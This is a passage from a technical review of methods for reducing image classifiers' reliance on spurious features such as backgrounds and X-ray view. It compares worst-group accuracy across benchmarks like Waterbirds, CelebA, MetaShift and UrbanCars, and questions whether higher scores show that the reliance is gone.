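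The full method in *DDB* scores 93.0% on Waterbirds. Keeping the edited images that its two tests would reject lowers the score to 91.3%, and leaving out the learned word for each class lowers it to 88.9%. Keeping the rejected images lowers the score by about 4 points on CelebA and 0.6 on MetaShift, so image quality seems to make some difference.

The result for the learned word is also unstable. The score is 90.5% when the word is learned from 10 pictures, 89.9% from 20, 93.0% from 30 and 90.3% from 40. There is no obvious reason for 30 pictures to work so much better than 20 or 40, and the published headline figure is the highest of the four. Their average is 90.9%. In the same paper, automatic feature reweighting scores 90.4% using only real images, and it also needs group labels only to choose its settings.

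None of these ablations isolates the extra weight that *DDB* gives to its generated images. Giving the same weight to real minority images would test whether the generated ones matter. The number of generated images appears to make little difference. On CelebA, *DDB* added 2,000 to 4,000 images of blond men and 1,000 or 2,000 of non-blond women, and every combination scored between 85.6% and 87.1%.

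### What people contribute

Group labels can have a large effect even when no network trains on them. *Just Train Twice* scores 81.1% on CelebA when its settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. Without those labels it scores 40.6%, lower than standard training does, according to figures that Luo and colleagues quote from earlier work. A similar method, Learning from Failure, drops from 77.2% to 24.4%. On CelebA, choosing the settings with group labels raises the score about as much as using a generator and a balanced set together.

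Ghosh and colleagues find spurious features without group labels, but they used the labels to decide how many images to generate for Waterbirds and CelebA. They note that a search over settings could replace this. Retraining the last layer on SAGE's generated balanced set, without its generated training images, gives scores from 84.1% to 88.6% on Waterbirds, depending on the size of the set. Choosing the best size by worst-group accuracy would also require group labels.

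In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a teacher accepts or discards generated images. When Bender and colleagues made these choices random on the toy Square dataset, the classifier fell to chance level after one round. It improved when the teacher was a human, an oracle classifier or a program with access to the correct masks. The team concludes that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images.

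But a random teacher also adds wrong labels to the training set. If the explainer has turned a bright square into a dark one, a random teacher will label the picture "bright" half the time. The experiment therefore shows that wrong labels do harm. A fairer control would add the same number of correctly labelled pictures, chosen without regard to the classifier's errors. The undirected diffusion edits come closest to this, and on Square they gained less than 4 points, compared with 43 for the full method. They support the team's conclusion better than the random teacher does, though they don't show how much of the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge and how much from the choice of images.

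### Comparing methods with the same supervision

A fair comparison has to be between methods that use group labels in the same way. The table below sorts methods by whether they use group labels for the training images, for fitting the classifier on validation images, and for choosing settings. It includes three methods this report has not yet named. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained network relies on most, then trains it further on what remains. DISC identifies spurious concepts and blends images so that the concepts occur equally in all classes. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network's errors to find likely minority images, then trains with a contrastive loss. Each entry gives worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, in that order.

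| Labels for training images | Labels for fitting on validation images | Labels for choosing settings | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | MaskTune: 86.4, 78.0, 66.3; DISC: 88.7, –, 73.5 | SAGE: 89.5, 85.7, 79.1 |
| No | No | Yes | *Just Train Twice*: 86.7, 81.1, 64.6; Correct-n-Contrast: 88.5, 88.8, –; *Decompose-and-Compose*: 92.3, 81.9, 78.3 | *DDB*: 93.0, 85.8, 81.2 |
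| No | Yes | Yes | Last-layer retraining: 92.9, 88.3, 72.8 | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | Group DRO: 91.4, 88.9, 67.1 | ASPIRE with group DRO: 92.8, 90.1, –; Yadav and colleagues: 92.5, –, 81.7 |
| Yes | No | No | – | Basu and colleagues: 88.1, 84.1, – |

(*DDB* could also belong in the third row, because it may learn its words from validation images selected by group label.)

On Waterbirds, the best method with generated images beats the best one without them by 0.8, 0.7 and 1.4 points in the three rows that include both. All three differences could be due to chance. The CelebA results are mixed. SAGE leads by 7.7 points among methods that use no group labels, and this gap is probably real even though the test set has only 180 blond men. DDB is 3 points behind Correct-n-Contrast, and ASPIRE's images add 1.2 points to group DRO.

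Generated images have their clearest lead on MetaShift, by 5.6, 2.9 and 14.6 points. The first two gaps are modest for a test with 201 cats, but the third is far too large to be luck. The lead may arise because the training set has no exceptions to the correlation for group DRO to weight more heavily, whereas a generator can put a cat on a park bench. The same reasoning fits Basu's severely biased version of Waterbirds, where group DRO's performance collapsed but Clustered DreamBooth's did not. But the 14.6 points on MetaShift also reflect the contrastive stage and prompts that named the spurious objects. Yadav and colleagues ran their ablation only on Waterbirds, so the images' share of the improvement is unknown on MetaShift, where it is probably largest.

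## Whether higher worst-group accuracy means the reliance is gone

If a new training method raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73% to 93%, the classifier makes fewer mistakes on its hardest group. Papers often claim more than this. Some say the classifier has stopped using the background, as Sadiku and colleagues do with "removes" in their title, and some imply that it has stopped using any spurious features.

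Showing that worst-group accuracy rose and showing that the classifier stopped using the background require separate evidence. Enough test images per group and a few repeated training runs can establish the higher accuracy. To show that the classifier no longer uses the background, a researcher has to change the background while keeping the bird the same, and find that the output stays the same. No single experiment can show that a classifier uses no spurious features, because each experiment tests only the features someone thought to vary. The best substitute is evidence that the classifier keeps working in settings nobody considered while repairing it.

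### Right in every group and still using the background

Kirichenko's team found that a network's score for a picture is close to the bird's contribution plus the background's. Suppose a clearly visible bird adds 3 points towards its correct label, and the background adds 2 points towards the label it usually accompanies. The classifier turns a score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A waterbird on water scores 5 and gets a probability of 99%, while a waterbird on land scores 1 and gets 73%. If landbirds behave the same way, worst-group accuracy is 100%, even though changing the background shifts the probability by 26 percentage points.

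Now suppose fog makes the bird harder to see, so it contributes only 1.5 points. On land its score is −0.5 and its probability is 38%, so the same classifier now gets it wrong.

Worst-group accuracy does limit how often the background can decide the answer. Imagine that every test waterbird appears once on water and once on land, and that the classifier is right about a share $a_1$ of the first pictures and $a_2$ of the second. Its answer changes with the background whenever it gets one picture of the pair right and the other wrong, so the share $f$ of changed answers satisfies

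$$|a_1 - a_2| \;\le\; f \;\le\; (1-a_1) + (1-a_2)$$

With accuracies of 97% and 93%, between 4% and 10% of the answers change. If all we know is that worst-group accuracy is 93%, at most 14% can change, compared with up to 80% if it is 60%. A high score is therefore evidence against heavy reliance on the background, but only for pictures like those in the test set. The score also measures only answers, so the background could still affect the classifier's probabilities, which matter to a hospital that refers every patient above a fixed threshold.

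### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a classifier trained on generated images. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature was the view. Patients who can stand usually get a PA image, in which the X-rays pass from back to front, and those who cannot often get an AP image, in which they pass from front to back. The researchers selected training images so that the view predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees. At the strongest setting, 81% of the PA training images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP ones.

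Their generator is related to diffusion models. Given an X-ray and its view, it converts the X-ray into noise, then reverses the process using the other view, which should preserve the patient's anatomy. If the classifier changes its answer, the view probably influenced that answer. Under standard training, the share of changed answers rose from 11% at the weakest correlation to 47% at the strongest. Mirroring the images or altering their colours did not produce a similar rise, so the classifiers were not just sensitive to any edit.

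In a second experiment, the researchers compared ways of repairing the classifier. These are the results at the strongest correlation, where AUC is the area under the curve:

| Training | AUC, real images | AUC, view flipped | Answers changed by the flip | AUC gap between views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
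| Ordinary augmentation | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
| View-flipped images added | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

Repeating the rare combinations gave the best AUC on real images and the smallest gap between the two views, but switching the view still changed almost half of the predictions. Adding generated images left a larger gap but reduced the changed predictions to 11.5%. Choosing the method with the smallest gap would therefore have meant choosing the one that relied more on the view.

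However, the gap is a difference in AUC, not accuracy. Within one view, AUC measures only whether sick patients score higher than healthy ones. A shortcut that adds the same amount to every PA score doesn't change that ranking. Accuracy at a fixed threshold would probably have revealed more of the problem, so the experiment is weaker evidence against worst-group accuracy than against group comparisons in general.

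The share of changed answers can also mislead, because it depends on the probability threshold. At the weakest correlation, where only 13% of training images show effusion, the share was 7.0% for standard training and 21.4% for repeated rare combinations. A classifier with standard training would probably rarely give effusion a probability above 50%, which leaves few answers to change. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than repetition creating a shortcut. Recording the change in probability as well would separate reliance from the choice of threshold.

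The edits may also alter more than the view. After edits to the view, a separate classifier agreed with the original diagnosis for 72.6% of the images, compared with 80.7% after edits to the patient's apparent sex and 82.7% after edits to age. Some of the changed answers may therefore be correct responses to an effusion that the generator erased or added, rather than evidence of reliance on the view. The test would understate the reliance, however, if traces of the original view survived in the edited image. In one version of the generator, a linear classifier could recover the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.967.

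Using another classifier to judge the edits brings in that classifier's shortcuts. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) raised this problem for CelebA in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. Researchers commonly use a network trained on CelebA to count how many facial attributes an edit has changed. That network can learn the dataset's correlations between attributes, and may then report several changes when an edit made only one. To limit this problem, Xing and colleagues trained separate classifiers to judge effusion in the two views. They also compared six outside classifiers on pictures in which their generator was meant to add or remove an effusion. The generator's measured success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on the classifier, although the six classifiers ranked competing generators in nearly the same order.

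A classifier could also pass the test by learning artefacts in the generated images. The paper's appendix describes guarding against this by using one version of the generator for training and another for the test, but the main text names the same version for both. If the appendix is right, the test is much more convincing, although two versions of the same generator may still produce the same artefacts.

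### Removing an object, or showing the cue alone

If the spurious feature is an object, a researcher can cover it and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Plumb and colleagues covered the people in photographs of people with tennis rackets, and the classifier changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. They repeated this test for roughly 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO. For 29 of them, covering one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time.

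The list shows why a correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a network uses. People appear in 54% of all training pictures and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the two are uncorrelated, but the classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes. Correlation also did not always lead to reliance. When the researchers built training sets with increasingly strong correlations for 13 pairs, the networks' accuracy on balanced data fell little or not at all for five of the pairs.

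After the repair, the same researchers again compared accuracy on unedited photographs, so that a network could not score well just by recognising grey boxes. The average accuracy gap between objects with and without their usual companion shrank by 14%, and the corresponding gap for false alarms by 28%, so most of the dependence seems to have remained.

Another test is to show a classifier the cue without the object, but the result depends heavily on the pictures. One vision transformer tested by MaungMaung and colleagues predicted "hummingbird" for 33% of the photographs that showed only the cue, but for 98% of generated pictures of the same kind. The generator had learned from six photographs that all four classifiers in the study misclassified, so the 98% figure applies to unusually misleading pictures.

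Their examples also raise doubts about what the cue is. The model predicted "hummingbird" from either a red flower or a red bird feeder alone, but not from the same flower in another colour. If someone recorded the cue as "flower" and fine-tuned the model on generated images of hummingbirds without flowers, it might still depend on red as much as before.

### Probes and relevance maps

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the background from a network's internal features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the background, but the network may not use that information to classify the image. Last-layer retraining, for example, raises worst-group accuracy without changing the features, so a probe would predict the background equally well before and after.

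Failure to find the information isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss a pattern that a more flexible one would detect. A better use of a probe is to move the features along the direction it found, for instance from "person" to "no person", and see whether the network's answer changes. Plumb and colleagues edited features this way to create training examples when they had no outlines of the people.

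A relevance map that highlights the bird doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the surroundings, though being able to see the highlighted bird can make the map look more persuasive than a probe. For one tennis photograph, a gradient-based map gave little sign that the classifier was using the player to detect the racket. Yet the classifier no longer detected the racket when the player was removed, and it still reported a racket when only the racket was removed. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a person.

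Elisha and colleagues use a method with a different guarantee. It passes relevance back through the network so that the total stays equal to the output score, but this does not guarantee that the score will drop if someone erases a highlighted patch. After their fine-tuning, a good map is also weak evidence, because the training directly rewarded good maps and could improve them even while accuracy fell.

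Saliency maps also show only which parts of an image the network relies on. On a tissue slide, a map centred on the tumour cells looks correct whether the network uses the cells themselves or their stain.

### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one planted spurious feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture combines a car, a background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and a second object to the right of the car (a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

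The researchers report how far accuracy drops when one cue or both stop matching. Subtracting those drops from the accuracy on the training mix gives:

| Training | Training mix | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
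| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Edited images (Chang and colleagues' method) | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Group DRO can move errors from one set of pictures to another and still look successful to a researcher who knows about the backgrounds but has never thought about the objects. When the objects keep their usual 95% correlation in the test pictures, group DRO raises accuracy on cars with unusual backgrounds from 80.5% to 89.2%. But accuracy on cars with an unusual object and an ordinary background falls by 17 points. If all four combinations of ordinary and unusual backgrounds and objects were equally common, average accuracy would be 74.6% both before and after group DRO.

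This happens because balancing the backgrounds leaves the objects as informative as before. A network that relies less on the background can rely more on either the car or the cow, and the cow is often easier to learn. The same could happen with generated images. If an edit changes the background behind a car but preserves the objects beside it, those objects keep their 95% correlation with the label. Redrawing everything around the car could break both correlations, as long as the generator doesn't add a cow whenever it draws a field.

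Li and colleagues did not test any classifier trained on images from diffusion models. The closest method they tested, by Chang and colleagues, erases objects and replaces surroundings. Li and colleagues count it among the methods that strengthen a shortcut because the accuracy drop for unusual backgrounds grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points. That increase is too small to mean much, and accuracy rose by 48 points when both cues were unusual. The paper's title best fits methods that use labels for only one cue, where the drop for the other cue often doubled or tripled.

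Methods that infer the groups from a first network's mistakes have a related problem. Networks learn the two cues at different times, so the number of passes before the mistakes are collected, which somebody might choose for convenience, can affect which shortcut gets worse. After one pass through the data, the standard network's answers agreed with the background on 83% of the validation pictures and with the object on 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When *Just Train Twice* collected its mistakes after one pass, the drop for unusual backgrounds shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for unusual objects grew to 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

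CutMix, an ordinary augmentation that pastes patches of one photograph into another, tripled the drop for unusual backgrounds to 45.0 points. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on Waterbirds without minority groups, adding CutMix and two other strong augmentations similarly lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

The researchers' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on shared features for each kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another layer estimates which kind of change a test picture contains and uses that estimate to weight the other layers' outputs. The method did best on pictures with unusual backgrounds and on those with both cues unusual. It also needs a list of the cues in advance.

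Such a list can easily be incomplete. The same team noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP was also affected, but less. Repairs aimed at texture or background increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points, but the class has only 50 test photographs, so the increase amounts to three photographs.

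### New pairings, new scenery and real photographs

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* reports the best result on backgrounds that the generator did not produce, a gain on the fox-and-wolf task, where all the test images are unaltered. Last-layer retraining did almost as well on that task, so this kind of transfer is real but not unique to generation. The paper infers reduced reliance from these scores, without swapping backgrounds to check.

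Every test image in Spawrious shows a dog breed against a background it never appears with in training. Background swapping by Roder and Schweighofer raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% on the medium one-to-one version and from 50.7% to 78.0% on the medium many-to-many version. It made almost no difference on the easy one-to-one version (88.9% compared with 89.1%). All the test backgrounds appear in training with other breeds, and the test images are also generated. The results are therefore better evidence of transfer to new combinations of breed and background than of transfer to new backgrounds or real photographs.

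Photographs of objects in unusual situations are a harder test. The repair by Plumb and colleagues helped on one such collection, UnRel, but on another, SpatialSense, average precision rose only from 20.3% to 20.7%, less than the variation between runs. None of these experiments measured how much a classifier repaired with diffusion images depends on a cue that the repair did not target. That is the most important evidence needed to support a claim about spurious features in general.

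### What a benchmark score can reward

Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious are all artificial. In the first two, researchers pasted the object onto the scene, which leaves edges and mismatched lighting around it. A classifier could use those edges to locate the bird and then ignore everything outside them. It would do well in all four Waterbirds groups, but the skill would be useless on an ordinary photograph. Training on pasted composites teaches the same skill.

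CelebA has real photographs, but *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that it is known for label noise and that the usual benchmarks are too unrealistic to be sufficient. If 5% of the labels in a group are wrong, a classifier that judges every picture correctly scores 95%, and one that scores 97% reproduces some of the labeling mistakes. In a test group of 180 blond men, 5% is only nine labels. Small differences between the best methods may therefore partly reflect how well they fit the errors.

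Tuning also affects the scores. Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that this choice would not depend on group labels. Group DRO then scored 82.2% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4%. Other settings differed too, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. Last-layer retraining, which gets its group information from a balanced set, scored 90.7% in the same experiment, much closer to its published 92.9%. Even plain accuracy reflects some group information here, because the standard validation set lacks the training set's correlation.

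Results for the same kind of model also vary widely between benchmarks. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP without further training had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds and between 79.6% and 92.4% on the six versions of Spawrious, a dataset of dog images. They attribute its success on Spawrious to the many dog pictures in its training data and to the weaker link between breeds and backgrounds there. Another team had measured a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for CLIP on Waterbirds. That difference may come from the wording of the labels or the version of the model, neither of which is an attempt to remove the reliance.

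### When the background is legitimate evidence

People also use context to identify objects. A brown shape far out on a lake is more likely to be a duck than a sparrow, so guessing duck is reasonable.

The Waterbirds training set illustrates how much the background can help when a bird is too blurred to identify by shape. If the world has the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, guessing from the background is right 95% of the time, while always answering "landbird" is right 77% of the time. A classifier that ignores the background would therefore be 18 percentage points less accurate on such birds.

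The view of a chest X-ray may be informative in the same way. Xing and colleagues consider it plausible that patients with severe effusion are less mobile and therefore more likely to have an AP image taken while lying down. Using the view could then improve diagnosis within one hospital, but a classifier that relied on it would give too many positive results at a second hospital that X-rays most of its patients in bed. Whether the view counts as a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used, so measuring the network alone cannot settle the question.

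Removing a model's reliance on context usually lowers its performance on data where the correlation still holds. In telling runways from streets, the repair by Plumb and colleagues lowered average precision on the original mix from 95.0% to 92.8%. On the full COCO set, the loss was 0.4 points. In UrbanCars, group DRO lost 6 points on the training mix when it used labels for both cues. A user who is sure the mix will stay the same has no reason to accept this loss.

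Defenders of worst-group accuracy can argue that a bird survey needs a classifier that works for every kind of bird on every background it will encounter. Accuracy on any mixture of these groups is at least as high as worst-group accuracy, whether or not some internal feature still responds to water. By this standard, last-layer retraining succeeds even though it leaves all the background information in the network. Removing that information could make the classifier worse at recognising distant birds.

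The reply is convincing for a survey that has a fixed set of known groups, tests on pictures similar to those in use, and does not use the classifier's probabilities. It is much less convincing for a researcher who knows about the backgrounds in UrbanCars but not the objects, because accuracy can rise in every known group while the classifier gets worse on pictures that nobody has thought to measure separately.
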